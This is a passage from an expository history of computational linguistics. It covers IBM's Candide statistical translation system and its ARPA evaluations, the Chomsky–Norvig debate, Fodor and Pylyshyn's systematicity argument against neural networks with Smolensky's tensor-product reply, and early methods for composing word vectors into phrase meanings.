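In an experiment with 40,000 sentence pairs, the method found some translations that a dictionary would also contain. "The" produced "le" with probability 0.610 and "la" with 0.178, and "not" produced two words with probability 0.758, usually "ne" and "pas". Less predictably, the most probable translation of "hear", at 0.992, was "bravo", because English-speaking members of parliament shout "Hear, hear!" where French speakers shout "Bravo!" The program had learned that one "hear" usually produces "bravo" and the other produces nothing.

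### Candide against Systran

In their first translation test, Brown and colleagues limited the English vocabulary to 1,000 words and gave the program 73 new French sentences from the parliamentary records. Only 5 percent of the translations matched the official version exactly, but 48 percent were acceptable if any legitimate translation counted. Another 37 percent were ungrammatical, such as "You need of the whole benefits available", where the official translation was "You need all the help you can get".

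In the following years the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) of the US Defense Department compared the system with Systran, a commercial program with hand-written rules and dictionaries. Systran's founder, Peter Toma, had worked on machine translation at Georgetown University. In the 1993 round, described in White and O'Connell's *Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program* (1994), each system translated 22 French texts, mostly about financial mergers, with some general news. Eleven native speakers of English rated the fluency of each sentence from one to five. For adequacy, they rated how much of the meaning of each fragment of an expert translation was present in the program's version. They also answered comprehension questions using only the program's version.

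| | Fluency 1992 | Fluency 1993 | Adequacy 1992 | Adequacy 1993 | Comprehension 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candide | .511 | .580 | .575 | .670 | .729 |
| Systran | .466 | .540 | .686 | .743 | .813 |

Candide wrote better English than Systran but conveyed less of the content. This is roughly what one would expect, because its language model gives higher scores to natural English whether or not it is faithful to the French. Still, the gap in adequacy shrank from .111 to .073 in a year, and the test texts were very different from the parliamentary debates that supplied most of Candide's training data. Novice human translators, mostly students, scored .833 for fluency and .840 for adequacy without machine help.

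In January 1994 ARPA invited more commercial systems to its evaluation. White, O'Connell and O'Mara (1994) report in *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* that Candide scored .524 for fluency and .638 for adequacy, behind the commercial system XLT with .554 and .786. Candide had probably improved since 1993, although the texts were different. Its scores were lower than in 1993, but the lowest possible rating now counted as 0 instead of .2, and on the new scale the 1993 scores would have been about .475 and .588. Systran had the lowest comprehension score of the French systems this time, .684 against Candide's .781.

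By then Candide was no longer purely statistical. According to Berger and colleagues, it reduced French verbs to their infinitives, translated names and numbers by rule, and rearranged English phrases to resemble French ones, so that "my aunt's pen" took the order of "le stylo de ma tante". It also used a second language model with a grammar that linked distant words. In IBM's own tests on 100 short parliamentary sentences, the number of correct translations rose from 45 in 1992 to 62 in 1993. The evaluations show that a system with learned probabilities at its core could compete with an established commercial product, but they do not show how much of its performance came from the probabilities and how much from the linguistic rules.

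### How the field turned to data

In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which US government agencies had set up to evaluate machine translation, concluded that it was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and saw no prospect of useful results soon. US funding for the field largely stopped for more than a decade. The committee's chairman, John Pierce of Bell Labs, was just as harsh about speech recognition, and in a 1969 letter he accused its researchers of behaving like mad inventors.

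Shared evaluations let funders check whether projects were making progress. ARPA's translation program included three projects with very different methods. Candide used statistics, Pangloss relied mainly on linguistic knowledge, and Lingstat combined the two. The same kinds of test were used for all three, on texts the systems had not seen. These evaluations favored methods that could improve their scores steadily, and learned systems could often improve with more data. The evaluations also required large shared collections of text. Jelinek recalled visiting the agency in 1987 to explain the need for one, and traced the founding of the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes such collections, to that visit.

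At a 1988 workshop on evaluation, Jelinek made his best-known remark: "Whenever I fire a linguist our system performance improves." People took it as an attack on linguistics, an impression he tried to correct in *Some of my Best Friends are Linguists* (2005). By his 2009 account, three linguists had joined the speech group on loan and later returned to their own department, rather than being fired. One of them, Stanley Petrick, had promised to "just make a little grammar" for the recognizer but never did, and the group turned to trigrams instead.

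Jelinek's group did not regard trigrams as a good theory of English and were "sure" that a grammatical approach would do better. In 1987 they paid the University of Lancaster to mark up the grammatical structure of a large collection of sentences, so that a program could learn a grammar from them. They rejected grammars that experts wrote by hand. They even wanted intelligent native speakers rather than linguists to do the markup, because they thought that quantity mattered most and errors would cancel out.

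In *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models*, Hall, Jurafsky and Manning (2008) measured how the field's main publications changed from 1978 to 2006. Their program found groups of words that tend to appear in the same papers, treated each group as a topic, and tracked how much of each year's output belonged to it. Probabilistic methods began to rise in 1988. Research on semantics and language understanding fell sharply over the same decades, reaching a low point around 2001. The method measures vocabulary, so it cannot establish that one trend caused the other.

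Some prominent researchers changed their minds, including Eugene Charniak, who had worked for years on programs that used logic to understand stories. In Brown University's *Charniak gets lifetime award* (2011), he said that he and many others had taken a "false track" in believing that the field's mathematics rested on logic and was therefore symbolic.

### Church's warning

Kenneth Church, who had helped bring statistics back into the field at Bell Labs, argued in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011) that the field had since forgotten why earlier researchers gave up statistical methods. In his account, opinion swings about every twenty years, with statistical approaches dominant in the 1950s, rules and logic in the 1970s, and statistics again in the 1990s. Church and his colleagues knew the objections when they revived statistical methods, but they preferred to do something simple that worked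 on part of the problem, and there was plenty of easy progress to make. He warned that once that ran out, students who had never learned the objections would have to rediscover them.

Church had three critics in mind: Pierce, Chomsky, and Marvin Minsky, who with Seymour Papert had analyzed the limits of simple neural networks in 1969. Minsky and Papert's point applies to any program that classifies a text by adding up a weight for each word. Suppose such a program should label "good" and "not bad" as positive, and "bad" and "not good" as negative, with a positive total giving a positive label. Let g, b and n be the weights of "good", "bad" and "not". Then g must be above zero and b below it. But n + g must be below zero, so n must be negative, and n + b must be above zero, so n must be positive. No weights can satisfy all four conditions, because "not" changes the contribution of the word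 after it and a sum of separate weights cannot represent that change.

Church expected translation systems to use increasingly rich linguistic structure, especially for languages with very different word orders. Some researchers were already moving in that direction, as IBM had with Candide. But within about five years, neural networks without any explicit grammar had overtaken those systems. Minsky and Papert's objection also does not apply to networks with several layers, which can compute combinations of words instead of adding up separate weights. Church's warning was better as a criticism of the statistical models of 2011 than as a prediction of what would replace them.

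### Chomsky and Norvig

Chomsky restated his case in May 2011 at a symposium for MIT's 150th anniversary. He said that statistical models of language had had some successes and many failures, and that their supporters counted a model as successful if it approximated unanalyzed data, a notion of success he called new in the history of science. He compared this to studying bee dances by filming swarms and computing what the bees are likely to do next. The predictions might be excellent, he said, but biologists want to know how bee communication works, and they learn that from carefully designed experiments.

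Norvig replied in the essay *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* (2011). He noted that search engines, speech recognizers and translation programs all depended on trained probabilistic models, and that describing facts accurately is a normal part of science. He also argued that linguistic facts are often matters of degree. Linguists classify English as a language that requires a subject, yet English speakers often say things like "Not gonna happen". A yes-or-no rule must either forbid such sentences or allow them everywhere, while a probabilistic model can represent how often and in what circumstances they occur. Norvig conceded that nobody can understand a model with billions of parameters by reading them, but thought researchers could still learn from where it succeeds and fails.

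The two disagree partly about what linguistics should explain. Chomsky wants a theory of the knowledge in a speaker's mind, and treats the sentences people produce as indirect and noisy evidence for it. Norvig thinks that speakers cannot interpret what they hear without weighing probabilities, so a theory of their knowledge has to include those probabilities. Candide's test scores could not have settled this disagreement, because they showed that probabilities are useful for translation, which Chomsky had no need to deny.

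The argument resumed with ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a March 2023 New York Times essay, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that language models learn humanly impossible languages as easily as possible ones, and so explain nothing about the human capacity for language. They also predicted that the models might misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John will not talk to people, by analogy with "John ate", which means that John ate something. Steven Piantadosi replied the same month in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, arguing that the models are real theories of language because they make precise predictions, and that they learn grammar from text without the inborn principles Chomsky considers necessary.

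The claim about impossible languages can be tested by experiment. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues trained small language models on English and on artificially distorted versions of it, such as versions with the words in random order or with grammatical markers placed by counting words. The models learned the distorted versions less well than English, which counts against the claim that they learn everything equally easily.

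### No representation of meaning

IBM's Candide system translated French words into English words through intermediate forms that were only tidied-up French and English. Unlike LUNAR and the program that learned from GeoQuery, it did not use formulas to represent the meanings of sentences.

Model 1 ignores word order, so it gives "L'homme mord le chien" the same probability as a translation of "The man bites the dog" and of "The dog bites the man", which contain the same words. The choice then depends on the language model, which will probably favor the wrong sentence if dogs bite men more often than the reverse in its training text. The later models would usually get this sentence right without determining who bit whom, because their position probabilities favor keeping words in roughly the same order.

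Brown and colleagues wrote that their model treated a sentence as a "structureless sequence of words", and they hoped to build later versions on grammars learned from data. The model could not treat "to go" as a unit that produces the French "aller", so it had to derive "aller" from "go" and nothing from "to".

Pereira suggested judging understanding by the questions a system can answer. A competent reader can say who did what to whom in each clause of a text. To translate, a program must get many such questions right, at least implicitly, but it can translate fairly well and leave many others unanswered. Candide could produce "The man bites the dog" from the French, but it had no way to answer "Who was bitten?"

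## Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument against neural networks, and Smolensky's reply

While IBM's researchers were building Candide, researchers who studied the mind were arguing over how people represent who did what to whom. During the 1980s, psychologists and computer scientists had revived neural networks as models of the mind, an approach called connectionism. One network, NETtalk, learned to pronounce written English from examples, and another learned to form the past tense of English verbs. Nobody had programmed the rules of pronunciation or grammar into them, and many researchers concluded that the mind might also work without symbols and rules.

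In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that thinking operates on structured symbols, and that neural networks can at most describe the machinery that carries out the operations. Their subject was the human mind, but critics of neural language programs have relied on the argument ever since.

### A formula and a node

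Fodor and Pylyshyn call a theory of the mind "Classical" if it makes two claims. The first is that mental representations have meaningful parts, and that the meaning of the whole depends on the parts and their arrangement. The second is that mental processes respond to this arrangement, so a single operation can apply to every representation of a given form.

Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two simple machines that infer A from "A and B". The symbolic machine writes expressions on a tape and has one instruction, which is to write P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears. The instruction works for "A and B", for "C and D", and for much longer expressions, because P is literally part of the expression on the tape. The neural network has a node for "A and B", a node for A and a node for B, and activity in the first node excites the other two. Only the first node's label contains A and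 B as parts, and the network would run the same way with different labels. To infer C from "C and D", it needs more nodes and connections, which it may or may not have.

Many connectionists represented an item by a pattern of activity over many units instead of by a single node. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that this makes no difference unless the parts of the pattern have meanings of their own.

### The argument in five steps

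1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it as well as describe it.
3. Structured symbols explain it, because the two thoughts consist of the same parts and follow the same rules of combination.
4. Networks whose representations have no parts do not explain it, because they can have either thought without the other.
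5. Networks can therefore at most describe how the brain implements a symbolic mind.

To support the first step, Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast speaking a language with memorizing a phrase book. Someone with a phrase book could learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers do not have gaps like this. If understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses, then thought has no such gaps either. They are also prepared to bet that most animals are systematic. An animal that can learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle should be able to learn to choose the one with the triangle larger than the square.

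Fodor and Pylyshyn preferred systematicity to productivity as a premise because it assumes less. Connectionists could deny that anyone's abilities are unlimited, since brains are finite, but they would find it much harder to deny that people who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John".

The second step answers the easy reply that a connectionist could build only networks that have a node for "the girl loves John" whenever they have one for "John loves the girl". Fodor and Pylyshyn agree that such networks are possible, but ask why nature would produce only these. In their view, a network's representations are like the items on a list, and any collection of items is a possible list.

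Fodor and Pylyshyn had no objection to networks as an account of how brain tissue runs a symbolic system. Such an account would not replace the symbolic theory, just as modeling the molecules in rocks does not replace geology. Connectionists who wanted more could insist on unstructured representations, adopt structured ones but keep association as the only mental process, or limit their claims to tasks such as statistical inference. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the first two options were hopeless and the third was modest.

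### Behaving systematically and explaining why

A network that understands both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" does not refute this argument. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, show why with an imaginary group of minds whose language has exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. If a is Ann, b is Bill and R means "sees", then aRb means "Ann sees Bill".

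The simplest way to store such a small language is as a list of its four sentences. A mind with the complete list behaves perfectly systematically, but any of the four could be missing. Since each sentence can be present or absent, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible lists, and some of them contain aRb without bRa. If every mind in the group has all four sentences, the list theory doesn't explain why the other fifteen lists never occur.

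Suppose the minds have a grammar with one rule, that any name followed by R and any name is a sentence. A mind that knows both names then has all four sentences, one that knows only a has aRa, one that knows only b has bRb, and one that knows neither has none. The grammar allows four sets of sentences instead of sixteen, and none of them contains aRb without bRa. With three names, it allows 8 sets instead of 512. The grammar explains the regularity because it rules out the exceptions.

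The language might still be implemented in the head as a list, which Goodale and Mascarenhas think is probably the most efficient way. But they argue that the list alone does not explain why it is always complete. Tests of a network's behavior therefore cannot settle the dispute with Fodor and Pylyshyn, who never denied that a network could behave systematically.

### How systematic is language?

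The first premise is only partly true of language. The usual meanings of "kicked" and "bucket" do not help a reader understand "the man kicked the bucket" when it means that the man died. Fodor and Pylyshyn use such idioms as evidence for their view, because where words do not make their usual contribution to meaning, systematicity disappears as well. For example, "the man kicked over the bucket" has nothing to do with dying.

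Some words seem to change their meaning with their neighbors. A good book is good to read, while a good rest leaves one refreshed. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that "good" has one meaning, roughly "answers to our interest in things of that kind", and the noun supplies the kind. This is why we know that a good flurg answers to our interest in flurgs, even if we don't know what a flurg is. They hold that "chicken" has two separate meanings, the animal in "feed the chicken" and the food in "chicken to eat". If "feed the" could turn a word for meat into a word for an animal, "feed the veal" would be normal English too.

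Smolensky had gone further, suggesting that a network would represent "coffee" differently in "can with coffee" and "man with coffee", with only a family resemblance between the two. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered with the inference that turtles are slower than Ferraris, because turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris. The conclusion follows only if "slower than" means the same thing each time. If the meanings are merely similar, someone has to specify a kind of similarity that keeps the inference valid.

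Each of these replies is reasonable, but together they use the same freedom to adjust meanings that makes the principle of compositionality so weak as a definition. Kent Johnson's objection, that anyone who calls a language systematic has already sorted its expressions into suitable categories, also applies here. However, the argument requires only a large amount of systematicity that is not a coincidence, and "John loves the girl" is a typical case. The exceptions still matter, because a symbolic theory needs an additional account of idioms and borderline cases, whereas a network that learns patterns of varying strength may cover them along with the regular ones.

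### Aizawa's objection to symbolic systems

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa attacked the third step, the claim that structured symbols explain systematicity. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) retells his counterexample. A machine has symbols for John, Mary, Jane, loves, hates and fears, and its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane" but none of the three reversals. The parts of each sentence and their arrangement determine its meaning, so the machine is compositional, but it is not systematic.

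A grammar that can apply its rules to their own output does not by itself explain systematicity. It may guarantee that any machine able to represent a sentence can also represent its negation, and the negation of that, yet still leave out "Mary loves John". A symbolic theorist must also assume that the mind's grammar has no such gaps.

Aizawa compares this with the astronomy of Ptolemy, who placed the Earth at the center of the universe. Mercury and Venus never appear on the opposite side of the sky from the Sun. Ptolemy's system can accommodate this only with the added assumption that the two planets' motions stay aligned with the Sun's, which nothing else in the system requires. In Copernicus's system it follows from both planets orbiting closer to the Sun than the Earth does. Aizawa thinks that symbolic and connectionist theories both need a similar added assumption to accommodate systematicity.

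Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that symbolic systems are systematic by default, because the simplest rule for a relation lets any name fill any place. Blocking some combinations requires dividing the names into classes and writing the rule for those classes, which makes the grammar strictly more complex. Aizawa's machine, for example, writes a "loves" sentence only if the lover comes before the loved one in the order John, Mary, Jane, so its program must contain this order as an extra condition. A list of sentences, by contrast, gets shorter with each sentence left out.

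This reply gives symbolic theories an advantage, though a smaller one than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed. The reply depends on the assumption that minds have the simplest grammar that fits their experience. That assumption is plausible, but it concerns how minds learn or evolve and is not part of the definition of a symbolic system. Connectionists can make comparable assumptions about how networks learn.

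Steven Phillips and William Wilson were dissatisfied with the "by default" answer and proposed a stricter one in 2014. They used category theory, a branch of mathematics that characterizes objects by the mappings between them, to pick out the symbolic theories that have to be systematic. One of its basic constructions is the product. For example, a product of the set of names with itself is a set of pairs that must contain exactly one matching pair for every choice of a first name and a second name. A set that includes (John, Mary) but not (Mary, John) is not such a product, because it has no pair with Mary first and John second. If minds represent relations by products, gaps like those in Aizawa's machine cannot occur. A critic can still ask why minds should use products rather than some set with gaps.

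### Storing a sentence as a sum of products

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, rejected the fourth step. They pointed out that connectionists had made numerous attempts to give networks structured representations, so whether networks had structure could not be the main disagreement. Fodor and Pylyshyn had written in 1988 that there were "no serious proposals" for building such structure into networks. Smolensky supplied one in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), where he explains that the work began as a response to their attack.

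Most networks of the time represented a sequence by reserving a block of units for each position. NETtalk, for instance, read seven letters at a time and had seven blocks, each with one unit per letter, so a "c" in the third block and a "c" in the fourth activated different units. Smolensky wanted to represent positions as patterns of activity too, so that the same units could represent all of them.

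He describes a structure as a set of roles and the fillers that occupy them. In "cats chase dogs", "cats" fills the role of subject and "dogs" the role of object. (The verb has a role as well, but it makes the same contribution to "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", so we can leave it out.) Every filler and every role has its own vector. Any numbers will do, within limits explained below:

- cats = (2, 1)
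- dogs = (1, 3)
- subject = (1, 1)
- object = (1, 2)

To bind a filler to a role, multiply each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's vector. The result is the tensor product of the two vectors, written with the sign ⊗. Then add the bindings together. For "cats chase dogs" this gives

cats ⊗ subject = (2·1, 2·1, 1·1, 1·1) = (2, 2, 1, 1)

dogs ⊗ object = (1·1, 1·2, 3·1, 3·2) = (1, 2, 3, 6)

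cats chase dogs = (3, 4, 4, 7)

For "dogs chase cats" the fillers change places:

dogs ⊗ subject = (1, 1, 3, 3)

cats ⊗ object = (2, 4, 1, 2)

dogs chase cats = (3, 5, 4, 5)

The two sentences have different vectors although they contain the same words. If we just added the vectors of the nouns, both sentences would have the vector (3, 4).

Smolensky calls the reverse operation unbinding. To recover the subject, we need a vector that keeps whatever is bound to the subject role and cancels whatever is bound to the object role. The vector (2, −1) does this. Multiplying it number by number with the subject vector and adding the results gives 2·1 − 1·1 = 1, and the same calculation with the object vector gives 2·1 − 1·2 = 0. We apply it to the first pair of numbers in the sentence vector and then to the second pair:

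- cats chase dogs, (3, 4, 4, 7): 2·3 − 1·4 = 2 and 2·4 − 1·7 = 1, which is (2, 1), the vector for "cats"
- dogs chase cats, (3, 5, 4, 5): 2·3 − 1·5 = 1 and 2·4 − 1·5 = 3, which is (1, 3), the vector for "dogs"

The vector (−1, 1) recovers the object in the same way. A network can do either calculation in one step, using the numbers in the unbinding vector as its connection weights.

### What the method can and cannot store

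Smolensky proved that unbinding recovers every filler exactly if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Vectors of two numbers allow only two independent roles, so adding a third role for the verb would require vectors of at least three numbers.

A shortcut is to use the role's own vector instead of the special unbinding vector. This gives the right filler, apart from a change of scale, if the role vectors are orthogonal, meaning that the products of their matching numbers add up to zero. The vectors in the example are not orthogonal, so applying (1, 1) to "cats chase dogs" gives (7, 11), which is two times "cats" plus three times "dogs". A network that used the shortcut with similar role vectors would tend to confuse subjects with objects, an error that no program like LUNAR would make for this reason.

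Adding the vectors for several sentences causes another problem. The vectors for "cats chase dogs" and "mice chase birds" have the same sum as those for "cats chase birds" and "mice chase dogs", because both pairs of sentences bind the same words to the same roles. Smolensky notes that a different choice of roles can avoid this. If the role of "cats" is "comes before dogs" instead of "subject", the sums differ.

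A filler can itself be a structure, which allows sentences to be nested. In "mice know that cats chase dogs", the four numbers for "cats chase dogs" would be the filler of the object role. But with role vectors of two numbers, each further level of nesting doubles the length of the sentence's vector. A network of fixed size can still store larger and larger structures, though with growing errors. Smolensky calls this graceful saturation and considers it an advantage over a memory that works perfectly up to a fixed limit and then has to leave something out.

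The method also answers Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection to networks with one feature for "John as agent" and another for "John as patient", which was that nothing connects the two features. In the example, "cats as subject" is (2, 2, 1, 1) and "cats as object" is (2, 4, 1, 2), and both come from the same vector (2, 1) by the same operation. Once a network has vectors for two nouns and two roles, the method defines a representation for every combination of them, so it is systematic by default in much the same way as a grammar.

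Smolensky proposed that a network store a parse tree as a vector and process it by satisfying many weak constraints at once, each involving small components of the vector, rather than by applying symbolic rules one after another. On this view, symbolic rules often describe what the network does usefully, but only approximately. He did not want networks merely to implement symbolic programs, because he thought the programs would then be faster and more tolerant of hardware faults but "just as brittle".

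### Fodor and McLaughlin's rejoinder

In 1990, Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin published a rejoinder, *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (reprinted 1991), which presents connectionists with a dilemma. If their networks cannot account for systematicity, they do not have an adequate theory of the mind. If their account relies on mental processes that respond to the parts of structured representations, they have at best described an implementation of a symbolic mind. Smolensky hoped that tensor products would avoid both outcomes.

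Fodor and McLaughlin deny this for two reasons. The first is causal. The formula bites(d, m) contains the symbol d, so whenever the formula is present, d is present and can affect what happens next. The vector (3, 4, 4, 7) does not contain (2, 1) in this sense, because only the activities of its four units, 3, 4, 4 and 7, can affect the rest of the network. The vector's parts also depend on which roles we assume. If (1, 0) were the subject role and (0, 1) the object role, the same four numbers would encode a subject (3, 4) and an object (4, 7).

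This objection seems the weaker of the two. A layer of the network with the weights 2 and −1 responds to the subject and ignores the object. If "dogs" replaces "cats" as the subject, that layer's output changes. The subject therefore affects the network's behavior even though no unit stores it separately.

Their other reason is that systematicity has to follow from the theory as a matter of law. Someone can wire a network to represent bRa whenever it represents aRb, but can just as well wire it not to, and connectionist theory is "absolutely indifferent" between the two. Smolensky's method defines a vector for "dogs chase cats", but connectionism doesn't require a network to use the method, or to process that vector sensibly if it has learned only from sentences in which cats do the chasing.

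Aizawa's machine shows that the same complaint applies to symbolic systems, which can also be programmed with gaps. If "by default" is a good enough answer for symbolic systems, it is hard to see why it isn't good enough for a network that uses tensor products. The computer scientist Robert Hadley also doubted that any existing network would do better than Smolensky's if Fodor and McLaughlin's analysis were correct, and argued that some networks do meet the demand for necessity.

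The other half of the dilemma is more difficult for Smolensky. If a network stores sentences as tensor products and unbinds them to find out who did what to whom, its processes respond to the parts of structured representations, as Fodor and Pylyshyn said they must. Whether this is merely an implementation depends on whether the vectors explain anything that the symbols don't. Confusions between similar roles and gradual saturation are candidates, since they follow from the vectors and not from the sentence structure. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997), Fodor still rejected Smolensky's solution, in which the vectors encode ordinary symbolic trees.

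Neither side gave way. Niklasson and van Gelder wrote in *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) that they knew of no major supporter of the symbolic view who had conceded in print that connectionists had explained systematicity. Some philosophers took positions in between, such as Eric Lormand, who agreed in *Connectionist Languages of Thought* that the 1988 argument fails but thought that its conclusion survives the counterexamples of Smolensky and others. In *Systematicity redux* (2009), Brian McLaughlin restated the dilemma and noted that the challenge presupposes that thought is systematic, which some critics deny.

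### The challenge in 2025 and 2026

Machine learning researchers now often present a new test or network as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, object that such work usually measures behavior, while the 1988 argument concerned representations. A network may pass a badly designed test by finding a shortcut, or fail a test because its other components don't use the structured representations it has. The paper therefore recommends combining strict behavioral tests with direct examination of a network's internal workings. It adds that a network that behaved systematically without systematic representations would answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument.

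For the behavioral tests, they adopt three levels that Hadley defined in 1994. A system is weakly systematic if it can process new combinations of words that have all appeared in the same grammatical positions before. A system that has learned "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim" needs only weak systematicity to understand "Mary loves John", because it has already met Mary as a subject and John as an object. A quasi-systematic system can do the same with embedded clauses. A strongly systematic system can also handle words in positions they never occupied in training, which Hadley considered the closest to what people do. Success with Fodor and Pylyshyn's own example may therefore be a modest achievement for a network, depending on its training data.

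Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, reduce the challenge to two criteria, compositional representations and structure-sensitive operations, and maintain that modern networks have not met them. In their view, a training method that reliably produced compositional abilities would refute Fodor and Pylyshyn, but a single network with those abilities would not, because Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that networks can implement them.

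Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the network with which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had claimed in 2023 to meet the challenge, and concluded that it does not behave systematically. They think that even training a network to behave perfectly would not be enough, because someone would still have to explain why there are no minds that can represent aRb but not bRa. In their view, connectionists have so far managed this only with considerable mathematical ingenuity and strong restrictions on the network's design, as Smolensky did.

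Eponon and colleagues extend Aizawa's comparison with Ptolemy to today's language models. They regard techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, as additions that compensate for an architecture that does not guarantee systematicity. But Aizawa's objection gives no reason to prefer symbolic systems, because it applies to them as well. An engineer may also be satisfied with a system that is systematic because of its training, even without a guarantee from its architecture.

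In the 1990 paper, Smolensky chose the role and filler vectors by hand, and he doubted that the learning methods of the time could get networks to develop representations of sentence structure themselves. Researchers have since used the DISCOVER method to investigate whether trained networks develop something like tensor products. If networks do, then Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that language requires structured representations but wrong to think that networks must lack them.

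## Building phrase meanings from word vectors

Smolensky chose the word vectors in his examples by hand. For a vocabulary of realistic size, researchers built them by counting which words appeared near each other in text, following the linguist J. R. Firth, who wrote in 1957 that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". From about 2008, several groups tried to combine such vectors into vectors for phrases and sentences. They hoped to keep the ability to measure degrees of similarity while using grammar to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

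### Vectors from counts

Coecke, Sadrzadeh and Clark (2010), in *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Distributional Model of Meaning*, give the example of a text in which "dog" occurs 6 times near "eat", 5 times near "sleep" and 7 times near "run". Its vector is (6, 5, 7). Suppose the same text gives (5, 7, 4) for "cat" and (0, 0, 8) for "car". The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

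cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + u₃v₃) / (length of u × length of v)

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. The vectors for "dog" and "cat" have a cosine of 0.93, and those for "dog" and "car" have a cosine of 0.67.

Real systems used up to tens of thousands of context words and as much as a billion words of text, and weighted the counts so that informative contexts mattered more. The results were often sensible. In one such system, the nouns most similar to "introduction" included "launch" and "arrival", but also "absence". Words with opposite meanings tend to occur in the same contexts, so counting contexts gives them similar vectors.

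One can, in principle, count the contexts of a phrase like "red car" as if it were a single word. But longer phrases are rarer, and most sentences occur only once, so no amount of text supplies reliable counts for them. Researchers therefore needed a function that computes a phrase's vector from the vectors of its words.

### Adding and multiplying

The commonest function was the sum or average. Mitchell and Lapata (2008), in *Vector-based Models of Semantic Composition*, compared it with multiplication. If u and v are the vectors of two words and p is the vector of the phrase, the two rules for the number in position i are

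pᵢ = uᵢ + vᵢ and pᵢ = uᵢ · vᵢ

Their example uses the context words "animal", "stable", "village", "gallop" and "jockey". With "horse" as (0, 6, 2, 10, 4) and "run" as (1, 8, 4, 4, 0), addition gives (1, 14, 6, 14, 4) and multiplication gives (0, 48, 8, 40, 0). Multiplication emphasizes the contexts the two words share, here "stable" and "gallop". It also discards "jockey", because "run" has a zero there.

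Neither rule accounts for word order. For example, with the context words "fur", "teeth" and "office", the vectors might be dog = (4, 3, 0), bites = (1, 5, 0) and man = (0, 1, 4).

- dog + bites + man = (5, 9, 4)
- man + bites + dog = (5, 9, 4)

Multiplying the word vectors gives (0, 15, 0) for both "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". One remedy is to weight the words by position. If the vectors are added with the subject counted double, "dog bites man" becomes (9, 12, 4) and "man bites dog" becomes (5, 10, 8). The vectors now differ, but only because the subject's contexts weigh more, and neither vector encodes who did the biting.

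Mitchell and Lapata tested the rules on a different problem, how a verb's meaning depends on its subject. For example, "glowed" is close to "burned" when the subject is a fire, but to "beamed" when it is a face. They paired 15 verbs with four subjects each and two possible synonyms, and 49 volunteers rated how similar the sentences were on a scale from one to seven. The table shows how well each method's similarities correlated with the ratings. The last row shows the average agreement of one volunteer with the rest, which is a reasonable ceiling for the methods.

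| Method | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|
| Addition | 0.04 |
| Verb alone, subject ignored | 0.08 |
| Weighted addition | 0.09 |
| Multiplication | 0.17 |
| Weighted mix of verb and product | 0.19 |
| Agreement among people | 0.40 |

Adding the word vectors did no better than ignoring the subject. Multiplying them did better but still fell far short of the ceiling. Every test sentence had the same structure, so ignoring word order could not lower a method's score.

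Addition did better in later results, partly for an arithmetic reason. Suppose "car" makes the word "garage" ten times as likely to occur nearby, and "red" makes it twice as likely. If the two effects are independent, "red car" makes it twenty times as likely. Mitchell and Lapata's vectors contained such ratios, so multiplying was the right operation. Many later vectors contain logarithms of ratios, and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the ratios. Abzianidze and colleagues use a similar argument to explain why plain addition is so hard to beat.

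### Adjectives as matrices

The independence assumption is doubtful for many phrases. A red Ferrari is red on the outside and a red watermelon on the inside, and a fake gun is not a gun. Baroni and Zamparelli (2010), in *Nouns are vectors, adjectives are matrices*, took their solution from Montague, who had treated an adjective as a function from one noun meaning to another. In their version the noun is a vector v and the adjective is a matrix B, a square table of numbers:

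p = Bv

Each number in the phrase vector p is a weighted sum of the numbers in the noun vector, with the weights given by the adjective's matrix. A single matrix for "green" could in principle shift the vectors of concrete nouns such as "chair" toward color and those of abstract nouns such as "initiative" toward politics.

To learn the matrices, Baroni and Zamparelli collected vectors for phrases that occurred often enough to count in a corpus of 2.83 billion words. For each of 36 adjectives, they then computed the matrix that best predicted the phrase vectors from the noun vectors, which required no manual labelling. They tested the method on 26,440 phrases, leaving each one out of the training data in turn. For each phrase, they ranked about 41,000 words and phrases by similarity to the predicted vector and noted the real phrase's rank.

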